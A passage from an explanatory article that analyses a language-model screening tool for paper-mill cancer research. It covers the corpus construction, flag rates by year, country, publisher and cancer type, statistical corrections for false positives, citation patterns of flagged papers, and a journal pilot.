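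It is much weaker evidence that the flags on Chinese papers are correct. The share of papers flagged depends on how many come from mills and on how often the model flags genuine ones:

share flagged = 0.87m + f(1 − m)

Here m is the share of Chinese cancer papers that come from mills, f is the false-alarm rate for genuine Chinese papers, and 0.87 is the model's sensitivity in the tests. Setting the share flagged to the unrounded 35.7% gives m for any assumed f. The examples below are this reference's own calculations.

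| False-alarm rate for genuine Chinese papers (assumed) | Implied share of Chinese papers from mills | Wrong flags among the 177,907 Chinese papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | about 3,000 (2%) |
| 10% | 33% | about 33,000 (19%) |
| 20% | 24% | about 76,000 (43%) |
| 30% | 10% | about 134,000 (75%) |

All four rows fit the screening result equally well. In the first row, nearly every flag is correct and two in five Chinese cancer papers come from mills. In the last, three quarters of the flagged papers are genuine. The result means the false-alarm rate is at most about 36%, a level it would reach only if no Chinese papers came from mills. The calculation assumes that the model catches 87% of the mill papers not yet identified, which may be too high.

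Almost a third of all flagged papers had no first author recorded in China, and Iran had the second-highest share of its papers flagged, at 20%. Most Iranian researchers do not speak Mandarin, so a model that had learned only the English of Mandarin speakers would be unlikely to flag so many of their papers. But a model that responded to non-native English in general, or to popular subjects in gene research, might flag them.

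Barnett's group has since found a difference between flagged papers and others that does not depend on wording. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that, in the group's study of 20 molecular oncology journals, flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than other papers within one to three years of publication, but had fewer readers. They also mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. According to 许, Barnett's explanation is that a mill's client buys citations along with the publication.

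The model never receives a paper's citations or readership, so this pattern suggests that flags reflect more than a way of writing. But country or subject could explain part of it. Honest researchers in one country who work on the same popular molecules may cite each other often, and a model that flagged papers on their subject would flag the whole group. It is harder to see why honest papers would have many citations but few readers, unless the readership counts omit services that Chinese researchers use.

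Comparing flagged and unflagged papers from Chinese institutions, in the same journals and on similar subjects, would help to separate these explanations, but neither Rediff nor 许 mentions such a comparison. If the flagged papers still had more citations and fewer readers than the unflagged ones, country could not explain the difference.

### How to settle the question

The team could get partial answers from scores it already has by calculating how often the model flags ordinary Taiwanese papers, leaving out the 600 highly cited ones chosen as controls. If the model flagged few of them, phrasing shared by Mandarin speakers would be an unlikely cause of the high Chinese figure. A high rate would be harder to interpret, since it could mean false alarms or undetected mill papers.

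The team could also run the model on Chinese papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported paper mills. Most are probably genuine, so a high flag rate would suggest that the model tends to flag Chinese research in general. A low rate would be only weak evidence against this, because researchers then worked on different subjects and microRNA studies were still rare.

A direct answer requires a large, hand-checked sample of Chinese papers from ordinary journals, which the checks proposed by Scancar and colleagues could provide. Investigators would choose the papers at random and check them without knowing the model's scores. They would do the same for papers from other countries, matched to the Chinese ones by year, subject and type of experiment, and then compare how often the model had flagged the genuine papers in each group.

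The matching separates the effect of country from that of subject. If the model flagged 10% of the genuine Chinese papers and 2% of the matched ones, it would probably be responding to language or some local convention. If it flagged 10% of both, the cause would more likely be the papers' subjects. Honest Chinese researchers would still receive a disproportionate share of false flags if more of them work on those subjects. If it flagged 1% of both, the objection would largely fail.

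The investigators would need about 430 verified papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. About 140 in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 5% and 15%.

Leaving out papers the investigators could not verify might make the model look better than it is, because well-funded laboratories may keep better records and write less formulaic abstracts. The investigators could calculate the false-alarm rate twice, first treating the unverified papers as genuine and then as mill products. If the difference between countries appeared in both calculations, missing records probably would not explain it.

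## Running the model over 2.6 million cancer papers

The cancer corpus contains nearly all the original cancer research in PubMed that has a usable English abstract. Scancar and colleagues built it by downloading all of PubMed in March 2025 and discarding records in four steps. The 9.87% figure is a share of the papers that remained, so its meaning depends on what they removed.

### From 38 million records to 2.6 million

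| Step | What the team removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Nothing | More than 38 million |
| Text checks | Papers whose abstracts were missing, not in English, cut short, unpunctuated or of unusual length | 24.8 million |
| Dates | Papers from before 1999 or after 2024, and duplicates | 20.2 million |
| Publication type | Reviews, clinical trials, retraction notices, corrections and anything else not classed as an ordinary journal article | 17.4 million |
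| Subject | Papers with no cancer keyword in the title or abstract | 2,647,471 |

The text checks removed more than 13 million records, probably mostly because they had no abstract. *The landscape of biomedical research*, by González-Márquez and colleagues, reports that 10.8 million of the 33.4 million records in an earlier copy of PubMed had no abstract and 4.7 million were not in English. The corpus therefore leaves out research published without an English abstract, including any that Chinese hospitals publish only in Chinese.

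Scancar and colleagues give their length limits of 250 and 4,000 in tokens, but the limits were probably in characters. The team followed the cleaning method in González-Márquez and colleagues' *The landscape of biomedical research*, which gives the same two limits in "symbols". Those limits removed only 0.9% of that paper's records, in line with the QUT team's figure of less than 1%. A minimum of 250 characters, or about 40 words, removes little more than fragments. If the team did count characters, the mistake is only in the description and does not affect the results.

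Scancar and colleagues left out reviews and clinical trials because they expect mills to write separate templates for these types, but they accept that mills may target them too. The share for all cancer publications could therefore be higher or lower than 9.87%. Filtering by publication type removed about 14% of the papers that had passed the date filter. Assuming the same proportion in cancer research, the overall share would be about 8.5% if none of the removed papers resembled mill products, and about 11% if they did so twice as often as the papers that stayed in.

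### Finding cancer papers by keyword

To select the cancer papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for 39 terms, counting British and American spellings separately. The terms include general words, such as "cancer", "tumor" and "chemotherapy", and names of diseases, such as "melanoma". The team adapted the list from the terminology of the US National Cancer Institute and from MeSH, the standard subject headings for papers in PubMed.

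The search used substring matching, which finds a term even inside a longer word. "Osteosarcoma" is not on the list, but it contains "sarcoma", so the search finds papers on this bone cancer. Similarly, "carcinoma" matches "adenocarcinoma". A short list can therefore cover hundreds of specialised names.

Substring matching also lets in papers that have nothing to do with cancer. Tumor necrosis factor is a protein that immune cells release during inflammation, and doctors treat rheumatoid arthritis with drugs that block it. An abstract about its level in arthritis patients contains "tumor", so the paper enters the corpus even if it never mentions cancer. An abstract that used only the abbreviation, TNF, would not match. "Chemotherapy" causes a similar problem because some researchers use the word for drug treatment of infections such as tuberculosis.

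The list also leaves out some cancer terms, including "hepatoma", an older name for liver cancer, and "meningioma", a tumour of the membranes around the brain. "Neoplasm" appears only as part of "myeloproliferative neoplasm". These gaps probably excluded few papers, since most abstracts on these diseases also contain "cancer" or "tumor".

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error but do not estimate how common they are. If 5% of the corpus were not about cancer, and the model flagged none of those papers, the flagged share among cancer papers would be 10.4% instead of 9.87%. The difference would probably be smaller, because many studies of inflammation report the same kinds of laboratory experiment as cancer papers, so the model is likely to have flagged some of the non-cancer papers too.

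The finished corpus covers 11,632 journals, which average about 228 papers each over 26 years. Few of these journals can specialise in cancer. Surgeons, radiologists and geneticists often publish cancer research in the journals of their own fields, and some journals may be included only because of stray matches.

### Scoring the papers

The model made a prediction for each sentence, about ten per paper and roughly 26 million in total. The team flagged every paper whose average sentence probability was above the threshold, then grouped the results by year, first author's country, publisher and journal impact factor. It also used AI to label each paper's cancer type and research area from the title, abstract and MeSH terms. Labelling mistakes could blur the differences between cancer types and between research areas.

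The corpus still included the 3,853 papers that the team had used to train and tune the model. These papers belonged in the run because its purpose was to count flagged papers in the literature, though a test of accuracy would have to exclude them. Removing them would have left out 1,926 papers already tagged as mill products.

Scancar and colleagues considered the number too small to affect their conclusions, and a simple calculation supports them. Even if the model had flagged all 1,926 mill papers and none of the 1,927 controls, removing these papers would lower the flagged share only from 9.87% to 9.81%.

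Even that small change would take the result outside the published 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90%. The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary by chance. The software draws papers at random from the corpus, returning each one before drawing the next, so some papers come up several times and others not at all. A standard bootstrap sample is the same size as the original collection. The software calculates the share of papers flagged in the sample, then repeats the process until it has done this 1,000 times. The interval normally covers the middle 95% of the results.

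The usual formula for a proportion gives almost the same margin:

1.96 × √(0.0987 × 0.9013 / 2,647,471) = 0.00036

The interval extends 0.036 percentage points either side of 9.87%. It is narrow because the corpus is large, and its full width is equivalent to about 1,900 papers.

The team screened nearly all the papers that met its criteria, so chance in the selection of papers is the smallest source of uncertainty. The interval does not account for genuine papers that the model flagged, mill papers that it missed, or the choice of threshold, controls and keywords. The model's specificity was 96% in one test and 99% in the other. If 90% of the corpus is genuine, the difference between those results amounts to about 83,000 false flags, more than 40 times the width of the interval.

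The bootstrap also treats papers as independent. If a mill produced 200 papers from one template, the model would probably flag most of them or miss most of them, and resampling individual papers does not account for this. The interval is precise about how many papers this model flagged, but it does not measure how many came from mills.

### The rise from 1999 to 2022

The model flagged around 1% of papers from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from the early 2020s. Scancar and colleagues report that it flagged 26,457 of 171,656 papers, or 15.4%, from one recent year, which they do not name. That year accounted for about a tenth of all flagged papers but only 6.5% of the corpus. QUT put the peak at over 16%, in 2022, which is compatible with the 15.4% figure if that figure is for a different year.

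The number of flagged papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022, meaning that it rose by about the same percentage each year. An exponential curve fitted the annual counts with an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Part of this growth came from the growth of cancer research itself, so the share of papers flagged is a better measure. It rose from 1% to 15% over about 20 years, doubling roughly every five years.

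Scancar and colleagues count the trend as indirect support for the model because it matches what is known about the growth of paper mills. But microRNA studies went from rare to common in cancer research over the same period, so a model that responded mainly to such topics would also have flagged more papers each year.

China's growing share of research could also have raised the overall rate, since the model flagged 36% of papers with a first author in China over the full period and 3.9% of all others. But it cannot explain the whole rise. If both rates had stayed constant, the model would have flagged at least 3.9% of papers every year, whatever the mix of countries. It flagged only about 1% in the early 2000s, so the rate must have risen in at least one of the two groups.

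The low early figures also need caution because most of the mill papers used for training appeared between 2013 and 2023. Scancar and colleagues warn that the model may have flagged few papers from before 2010 because it had few examples from that time, rather than because mill papers were rare then. Some older mill papers may remain unidentified, and if the model misses a larger share of them than of recent ones, the increase looks steeper than it was.

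If there were no paper mills in the early 2000s, nearly all the flags from those years are false alarms, which would put the false-alarm rate for that period at about 1%. This is close to the 0.9% in the external test, and it comes from ordinary papers instead of a chosen set of controls. The rate may not hold for later research, which includes many more honest studies on the subjects that mills favour.

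### The dip after 2022

The number of flagged papers declined slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest three possible explanations:

- Publishers and researchers may have begun to stop paper mills.
- Mills may have adopted new templates after the rise of generative AI, so that the model recognises fewer of their papers.
- PubMed may not yet have listed all the papers from the most recent years.

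QUT reported that both the number and the share of flagged papers peaked in 2022. A delay in listing papers on PubMed would reduce the number flagged after 2022, but it could explain the fall in their share only if flagged papers take longer than others to be listed.

Action by publishers could plausibly explain the dip, since Wiley has closed journals and some publishers now use screening tools. Retractions would have had little effect on the count, because a retracted paper stays in the corpus if its abstract is intact. If closures and screening caused the dip, it should be largest at the publishers that acted most strongly.

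New templates would instead lower the flagged share even at publishers that had changed nothing. The dip could then be misleading, because mills might be selling as many papers as before. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 fits the timing, but mills may also change their templates without AI.

The dates of the training papers could also produce a dip. Their number also peaks in 2022, so the team had few examples from 2023 and 2024. The model may therefore be best at recognising templates from 2022 and the years just before. The team could check this by retraining the model with more recent retractions and screening the same papers again. If the dip disappeared, the cause would probably be a shortage of recent examples rather than a decline in mill activity.

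### Countries

| First author's country | Papers in the corpus | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 497,672 | 177,907 | 36% |
| Iran | 33,935 | 6,801 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 10,308 | 1,607 | 16% |
| Egypt | 14,618 | 2,229 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 6,578 | 883 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 6,615 | 870 | 13% |
| United States | Roughly 500,000 (estimated from the share) | 10,511 | 2% |

China accounts for 19% of the corpus but 68% of the flagged papers. The United States has the second-most flagged papers, mainly because it publishes so much. It publishes roughly as many cancer papers as China, but China has about 17 times as many flagged.

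The five countries between them in the table have high percentages but together contributed only 12,390 flagged papers, less than 5% of the total. Scancar and colleagues ranked only the 25 countries with the most flagged papers, so a country that publishes little cancer research could have a higher percentage than Iran and not appear in the ranking.

### Publishers and high-impact journals

Among the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers, the highest percentages belong to small and medium-sized companies.

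| Publisher | Flagged papers | Share of its cancer papers |
|---|---|---|
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 45% |
| E-Century Publishing | 4,620 | 44% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 38% |
| Ivyspring International | 3,065 | 30% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 30% |
| Springer Nature | 40,293 | Around 10% |
| Elsevier | 39,753 | Around 10% |
| John Wiley and Sons | 28,330 | Around 10% |

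Verduci Editore's figure comes entirely from *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and International Scientific Literature's entirely from *Medical Science Monitor*. The three largest publishers account for 41% of the total, with flagged papers in more than 500 journals. They publish so much of the corpus that their average is bound to be close to the overall one, so a share near 10% does not show that their checks are unusually good or bad.

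Scancar and colleagues note that earlier investigators had found problematic papers at the publishers with high percentages, and that the Chinese government had criticised some of them. For Spandidos, the model's agreement with these earlier findings comes partly from its training data. Spandidos was the second most frequent publisher among the mill papers used for training, so the model may have learned features of Spandidos abstracts in general. Wiley supplied even more of the training papers but has only an average percentage, so a large presence in the training data does not automatically lead to a high one.

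The model also flagged papers in journals with high impact factors. Among the top 10% of journals in each year, it flagged few papers from the early 2000s, but 3,383 of 28,991 (11.7%) from 2022, compared with a peak of over 16% for all journals. The training controls from elite journals would tend to lower the scores of papers written in a similar style, so the 11.7% figure is unlikely to result from bias against prestigious journals.

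The impact factor needed to enter the top 10% also rose, from 3 in 1999 to 7 in 2021. Scancar and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish may have increased both impact factors and the number of flagged papers. Flagged papers could also have raised impact factors directly, since they received more citations than other papers in the later study of 20 journals. A journal that published many of them might therefore have moved into the top 10%.

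### Cancer types and research areas

Gastric cancer has the highest share of flagged papers, at 22% (18,398 of 82,690). Bone cancer follows at 21% (8,458 of 39,433) and liver cancer at 20% (26,730 of 136,719). Most other types are between 10% and 15%, and breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers have the lowest shares. QUT also said lung cancer had an especially high rate, but Scancar and colleagues single it out only for having the most flagged papers of any type (28,435).

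Scancar and colleagues offer several explanations for the gastric and liver figures. Both cancers are common in China, so Chinese researchers have good reason to study them. Both are also overrepresented among misidentified cell lines, with gastric cancer accounting for 25% of them and liver cancer for 15%. Paper mills may have exploited popular subjects where faulty materials were already widely used, or they may have written early templates for these cancers and kept adapting them.

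The mix of countries might by itself explain why the flagged share differs between cancer types. If the model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of others regardless of cancer type, gastric cancer would reach 22% with about 58% of its papers from China, and liver cancer would reach 20% with about half. Comparing cancer types among Chinese papers alone would show whether other factors contribute.

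Local disease patterns are a weaker explanation for the bone cancer result, since bone cancer is rare everywhere. Heavy reuse of a template is a better explanation, because *The landscape of biomedical research* describes formulaic osteosarcoma papers. Country of origin could still play a part, because nearly all of those papers had authors at Chinese hospitals.

The model flagged more than 10% of papers in each of three research areas: cancer biology and other fundamental research, treatment, and diagnosis and prognosis. It flagged less than 2% in epidemiology, in health policy and services, and in supportive and end-of-life care. A paper can belong to more than one area, so the area counts add up to more than the total.

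This contrast fits other evidence that mills prefer laboratory subjects. But the figure for epidemiology may be too low, because epidemiology papers were slightly overrepresented among the mill papers the model missed in testing.

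## What a flag means and how flags have been used

A flag means that a paper's average sentence score was above the team's threshold. Showing that a paper mill produced the paper, or that its authors committed fraud, requires evidence beyond the score.

### Resemblance, origin and fraud

A flag is evidence that a paper's title and abstract are worded like those of retracted paper-mill papers. Scancar and colleagues list several reasons a paper might be flagged. It may come from a mill or show signs of some other misconduct. It may be original work that a mill copied, or original work whose authors took inspiration from mill papers. Or the model may have made a mistake. A mill produced the paper only in the first case, although the resemblance may be real in most of the others too.

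To show that a mill produced a paper, an investigator needs evidence from outside the abstract, such as an advertisement offering places on the paper's author list or a figure that also appears in an unrelated team's paper.

An accusation of fraud is a claim about what particular people did and knew. Suppose a hospital doctor pays a company to run experiments and write up the results, and the company invents the data. The paper is a mill product, and the doctor concealed the company's role but may have believed that the experiments took place. A colleague who only lent their name to the paper may know even less. Fraud also occurs without mills, since a scientist can fabricate data alone and describe them in an abstract that doesn't resemble any template.

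Scancar and colleagues say they do not intend "to accuse anyone of fraud" and describe flags as "signals requiring human judgment". But they are less careful about attributing flagged papers to paper mills, concluding that the rising share of flagged papers "indicates that paper mills have grown in ambition" and now target journals with higher impact factors. That conclusion follows only if most of the flags are correct and the model's error rate has not risen over the same years. The headline of 许's news article on the group's later study goes further, contrasting papers faked by mills with genuine ones, although the study compared flagged papers with unflagged ones.

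### How often a flag is right

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that really come from paper mills. A model with a sensitivity of 87% can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags, if mill papers are rare enough. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × m) / [sensitivity × m + (1 − specificity) × (1 − m)]

Here m is the prevalence, the share of all papers that come from mills. The numerator is the share of all papers that the model flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly.

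Nobody knows what share of cancer research papers come from paper mills. Scancar and colleagues assumed 10% for illustration and got a positive predictive value of about 0.7, so around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. The table applies the error rates from both validation tests to 10,000 papers, assuming 1,000 come from mills. The table and the other calculations of predictive value, prevalence and false alarms in this section are this reference's own, except where they reproduce the team's figure.

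| | Internal test's error rates | External test's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers flagged | 866 of 1,000 | 872 of 1,000 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 393 of 9,000 | 78 of 9,000 |
| All papers flagged | 1,259 | 950 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 92% |

The team's figure matches the internal test. With the external test's specificity, the value rises to about 0.9 and fewer than one flag in ten is wrong. The model finds almost the same number of mill papers in both columns, so nearly all the difference comes from wrongly flagged genuine papers, since genuine papers outnumber mill papers by nine to one.

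The assumed prevalence of paper-mill papers also matters. Adam Day of Clear Skies estimates it at closer to 3% in biology and medicine, but possibly much higher in some subfields, such as cancer, according to The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research*.

| Assumed prevalence | Positive predictive value, internal test | Positive predictive value, external test |
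|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |

Some of these combinations do not fit the results of screening the cancer corpus, where the model flagged 9.87% of papers. With a prevalence of 3%, it should have flagged 6.8% at the internal test's error rates, or 3.5% at the external test's. The combination behind the team's figure of 0.7 does not fit either, because it would imply a flagged share of 12.6%. The flagged share can therefore be used to estimate the prevalence, and there is a standard method for doing so.

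### Correcting the 9.87%

The flagged share is the bottom line of the formula above, the sum of correct and wrong flags. Solving for m gives:

m = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They use it to estimate how many people in a population have a disease from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test.

With the internal test's rates, the numerator is 0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1 = 0.0551 and the denominator is 0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1 = 0.8223, so m is 6.7%. With the external test's rates, m is 10.4%.

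| Estimate for the cancer corpus | Internal test's error rates | External test's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers from mills | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Number of papers from mills | about 177,000 | about 276,000 |
| Correct flags | about 153,000 | about 241,000 |
| Wrong flags | about 108,000 | about 21,000 |
| Mill papers missed | about 24,000 | about 35,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 92% |

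Wrong flags make the flagged share higher than the true prevalence, and missed mill papers make it lower. At the external test's error rates, the two nearly cancel, and the corrected share is slightly above the raw 9.87%. At the internal test's rates, wrong flags outnumber missed papers by more than four to one, so the corrected share is well below 9.87%. The positive predictive value is then also lower than the team's 0.7, because these rates imply fewer mill papers than the 10% the team assumed.

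The estimate is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 90.1%, wrong flags alone would account for the whole 9.87%, and the formula would give a prevalence of zero. The internal test's confidence interval for specificity runs from 92.5% to 97.5%, which corresponds to a prevalence of 3% to 9%.

The estimate could also be too low, because the model may catch a smaller share of the mill papers that nobody has identified yet. If it catches only 60% of all mill papers, the estimate rises from 6.7% to about 10% with the internal test's specificity, and from 10.4% to about 15% with the external test's. An estimate of about 7% or 10% is therefore right only if the error rates measured in one of the tests also hold across the cancer literature.

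### What the low flagged shares rule out

Some parts of the corpus provide a check on specificity that does not depend on the team's controls. The flagged share of any group of papers is a weighted average of the model's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, so it cannot be lower than both. Unless the model flags genuine papers more often than mill papers, the false-alarm rate in a group is therefore at most the share flagged.

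This limit is about 1% for the early 2000s, about 2% for US papers, and 3.9% for all papers with a first author outside China.

These limits are below the 4.4% false-alarm rate in the internal test. At that rate, the model would have flagged about 22,000 of the roughly 500,000 US papers even if none came from mills, but it flagged only 10,511. The external test's 0.9% is therefore probably closer to the true rate for most of the world's cancer research. This is some of the best evidence in the model's favour because it comes from hundreds of thousands of ordinary papers.

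Even when a model has a low false-alarm rate, many of its flags can be wrong. If the model wrongly flags 0.9% of genuine US papers and flags 2% of all US papers, roughly two in five of its US flags are wrong. With the same false-alarm rate, fewer than 2% of its flags on Chinese papers would be wrong, because it flagged a much larger share of those papers. An editor would be wrong to treat the two flags as equally strong evidence, even if the model were equally accurate for both countries.

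But there is no good reason to assume it is equally accurate. For Chinese papers the limit is 36%, which is too high to be very informative. The US and early figures cannot be used instead, because honest but routine gene studies, the papers most at risk of a false flag, may be much more common in recent Chinese research.

About two thirds of all flags are on Chinese papers, so the reliability of the overall result depends largely on the unknown false-alarm rate for those papers. The next table uses an assumed false-alarm rate of 1% for papers from other countries and an assumed sensitivity of 87% for all papers.

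| False-alarm rate for genuine Chinese papers (assumed) | Share of the whole corpus from mills | Positive predictive value of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | 91% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 79% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 63% |
| 30% | 4.6% | 41% |

All four rows reproduce the numbers of Chinese and other papers that the model flagged. Even in the last row, mills would have produced more than 120,000 of the cancer papers, so a high error rate casts less doubt on the conclusion that the problem is large than on any individual flag.

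### Citations and readers of flagged papers

Barnett's group has also examined flagged papers' citation patterns, which the model cannot detect. Earlier research had found that paper mills often cite their own papers, and Scancar and colleagues suggested that this may be part of the service to clients who pay for citations. If most flagged papers come from mills, they should have unusual citation patterns.

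The group posted its results on bioRxiv in May 2026 and published them in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. The model had flagged 4,085 of the 33,159 papers, which dated from 2012 to 2023. According to 许, *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers. It began publishing in 2020, so it had fewer papers to flag, and its abstracts may resemble those of the elite journals that supplied many of the model's controls.

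Rediff reported that flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others but had fewer readers, and that they mostly cited one another. 许 adds that the citation gap was widest in the first years after publication and then narrowed.

Early citations are particularly valuable to a journal because the standard impact factor counts citations to papers from the previous two years. To estimate how much flagged papers contributed, the group devised a similar measure of average citations per paper, the two-year citation rate. It found that flagged papers may have inflated the rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year. Flagged papers accounted for 57% of the citations at that journal and at *Molecular Cancer*.

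Both journals belong to BioMed Central, part of Springer Nature. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, told reporters that the company was reviewing the findings and would act where appropriate, but declined to say during the review whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors. René Aquarius of Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen welcomed the study as confirming something research-integrity investigators had long suspected. The summary of QUT's October release, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), is more guarded, calling the manipulation "likely".

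Day objected that false positives might have affected these findings, and Barnett replied that the sample was large enough for the trends to hold. Between about 250 and 1,300 of the 4,085 flags would be wrong at the error rates from the two validation tests. Whether these errors affect the findings depends on which papers were wrongly flagged.

If the wrongly flagged papers are much like the unflagged ones, the true difference in citations is larger than the one the group measured, and Barnett's reply is sound. Suppose that mill papers receive twice as many citations as genuine papers, and that 30% of flagged papers are genuine. Flagged papers would then average 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 times as many citations as genuine papers.

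The wrongly flagged papers could also have something in common that attracts citations. Suppose half the flagged papers are honest studies of a fashionable molecule with twice the usual number of citations, and the other half are mill papers with the usual number. Flagged papers would then average 1.5 times the usual number, which is within the reported range, even though nobody had manipulated citations. A large sample would not prevent this error.

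A shared topic or country could also explain why flagged papers cite one another, and the timing of the citations does not show whether they were bought. A client who buys citations probably wants them soon, for a promotion or a grant, but papers on a fashionable subject also get most of their attention early.

The combination of many citations and few readers remains the most persuasive part of the study, because someone paid to cite a paper doesn't need to open it.

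Besides comparing flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, the group could check whether the citations make sense. If a flagged paper on a stomach cancer gene cited several flagged papers on unrelated diseases, neither a shared topic nor a research trend would explain the citations.

In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra and colleagues separately identified 91 *Molecular Cancer* papers that contained wrongly identified RNA or DNA sequences. Google Scholar listed 7,932 citations to these papers, an average of 87 each, and 33 of them had at least 100. Only ten had published corrections, mostly because of concerns about images. The citation counts show that other researchers have relied heavily on work with basic errors in a journal where the model has flagged many papers. They are not evidence of bought citations, since papers in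 a prominent journal normally receive many and the figures include no comparison with the journal's sound papers.

### The pilot at three journals

Scancar and colleagues report that three journals from an unnamed "major publisher" have already built the model into their online submission systems to screen new cancer research manuscripts. In its January release, QUT (2026) said the tool would let editors identify suspect manuscripts before sending them to peer reviewers.

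Editors make the final decision, using their own expertise and several detection tools. A flagged manuscript gets a second round of scrutiny, and the journals reject it only if serious problems with its integrity are found.

If a journal received 500 cancer manuscripts a year, 50 of them from paper mills, the model would flag 43 of the mill manuscripts and 20 genuine ones at the internal test's error rates. Staff could investigate those 63 manuscripts instead of all 500, but rejecting all 63 would turn away 20 genuine papers a year. The model would also miss seven mill manuscripts, so an unflagged paper could still come from a mill.

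The proportion of flags that are correct would differ greatly between journals. The Conversation describes an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, in which the suspect share ranged from 2% to 46% across journals. At those two shares, the positive predictive value would be 29% and 94% with the internal test's error rates, and 67% and 99% with the external test's. An editor therefore needs a rough idea of what share of the journal's submissions come from mills before deciding how much to trust a flag.

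Further checks can make the case against a flagged manuscript much stronger. At the internal test's error rates, the model flags mill papers about 20 times as often as genuine ones. If one manuscript in ten comes from a mill, a flagged manuscript has about a 70% chance of being a mill paper. If staff then find a duplicated image, and such images are ten times as common in mill papers (an invented figure), the chance rises to about 96%.

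This multiplication works only if the two signs are independent both among genuine papers and among mill papers. A second program trained on the same retracted abstracts would tend to make the same mistakes as the first, so its agreement would add little. Checks of images, reagents and raw data are more useful because they use evidence the model never receives.

Scancar and colleagues say they collected no data during the pilot, so there are no published figures on how many manuscripts the model flagged or how often the editors found serious problems in them. To measure the model's performance, the journals would have to apply the same checks to a random sample of unflagged manuscripts. If editors investigate only flagged manuscripts, they will find most problems there whether or not the model works, and they will not discover which problem manuscripts it misses.

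The same habit could affect later versions of the model. QUT said the team plans to improve it as more confirmed cases become available and to extend it to other fields. If many of those cases are found because the model flagged them, the new training examples will mostly be papers of a kind it already detects. Cases that investigators found by other means would do more to help it detect the kinds it misses.

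### What the team keeps secret

The journals do not tell authors when the model flags their manuscripts, to stop mills from adapting their templates. A mill that knew could submit several versions of one manuscript, see which were not flagged, and learn how to write later ones.

Flags can also harm honest authors. Someone who wrote one of the 20 genuine manuscripts in the example above might wait longer for a decision or be asked for raw data without knowing why. If the editor then rejected the paper for an unrelated reason, the author could not tell whether suspicion had played a part. Editors can reduce this problem without revealing the flag by asking the author specific questions, such as where a cell line came from, and considering the answers before they decide.

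The team also withholds its code and fine-tuned models "to prevent potential misuse by people seeking to evade fraud detection". With a copy of the model, a mill could score a draft, reword the highest-scoring sentences and repeat until the average score fell below the threshold. The mill could use a chatbot for the rewording and would not need to understand what the model had learned.

Secrecy makes this harder but does not prevent it. The training data come from public sources, and the published article describes the method in enough detail for a competent programmer to build a similar model. A mill could test its drafts on that model. Because it would have learned from the same papers as the real one, wording that lowered its scores would often lower the real model's scores too. The mill would be less sure of the result than if it had the real model, especially without knowing the threshold,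 and many mills may not think it worth the effort.

Outside researchers are more limited because they cannot run the model on a set of verified Chinese papers, find out which words raise a score, or check whether retraining changes the results. They can study the method by building a substitute, but it may not have the same faults as the model that produced the published figures.

Barnett will provide the list of flagged papers "upon reasonable request". Researchers could use its PubMed identifiers to calculate what share of papers from a given country, year and subject were flagged, or to draw a random sample of flagged papers and inspect their images and reagents. A publisher could use the list to decide which of its own papers to investigate. But the list only shows which papers the model flagged, so it would not help a researcher who wanted to test the model on new text.

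The risk to honest researchers is a good reason not to post the list openly, although Scancar and colleagues do not give it. The corrected estimates imply that between 21,000 and 108,000 of the flagged papers may be genuine. If the list were public, an appointments committee could easily take an entry as proof of fraud, and the author would have no score or explanation to challenge.

The team could allow more checking without releasing the model. An independent group could assemble verified papers, send the team their titles and abstracts without labels, and publish the error rates. The team could also give selected researchers supervised access and limit how many texts they could score. Either arrangement would provide the missing evidence on false alarms while giving mills little they could use. The case for such a test is stronger because the tool already influences editors' decisions.

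### The BMJ's editorial

The BMJ published an editorial on the study on 26 March 2026 by Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina, who had studied retracted mill papers. In the extracts that Pakenham-Walsh posted, they call the study "a timely and necessary contribution" and write that it shows large-scale detection "might be feasible". This cautious wording concerns detection in general more than the accuracy of this model.

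The BMJ editorial *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), reproduced on a BMJ website, opens by explaining why mill papers are hard to detect. The papers are scattered across many journals, and editors usually examine them one at a time. Checking after publication depends on a small number of specialists. Some journals may have little incentive to admit to large-scale contamination, and some editors have reportedly taken part. Many researchers are also unaware of the problem.

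A screening model helps most with scattered papers, and it can save specialists time by flagging which ones to check. It doesn't help when a journal is unwilling to look for problems. The citation study makes that obstacle look more serious, since a journal has a reason to leave flagged papers alone if they raise its citation rate by 10% or more.

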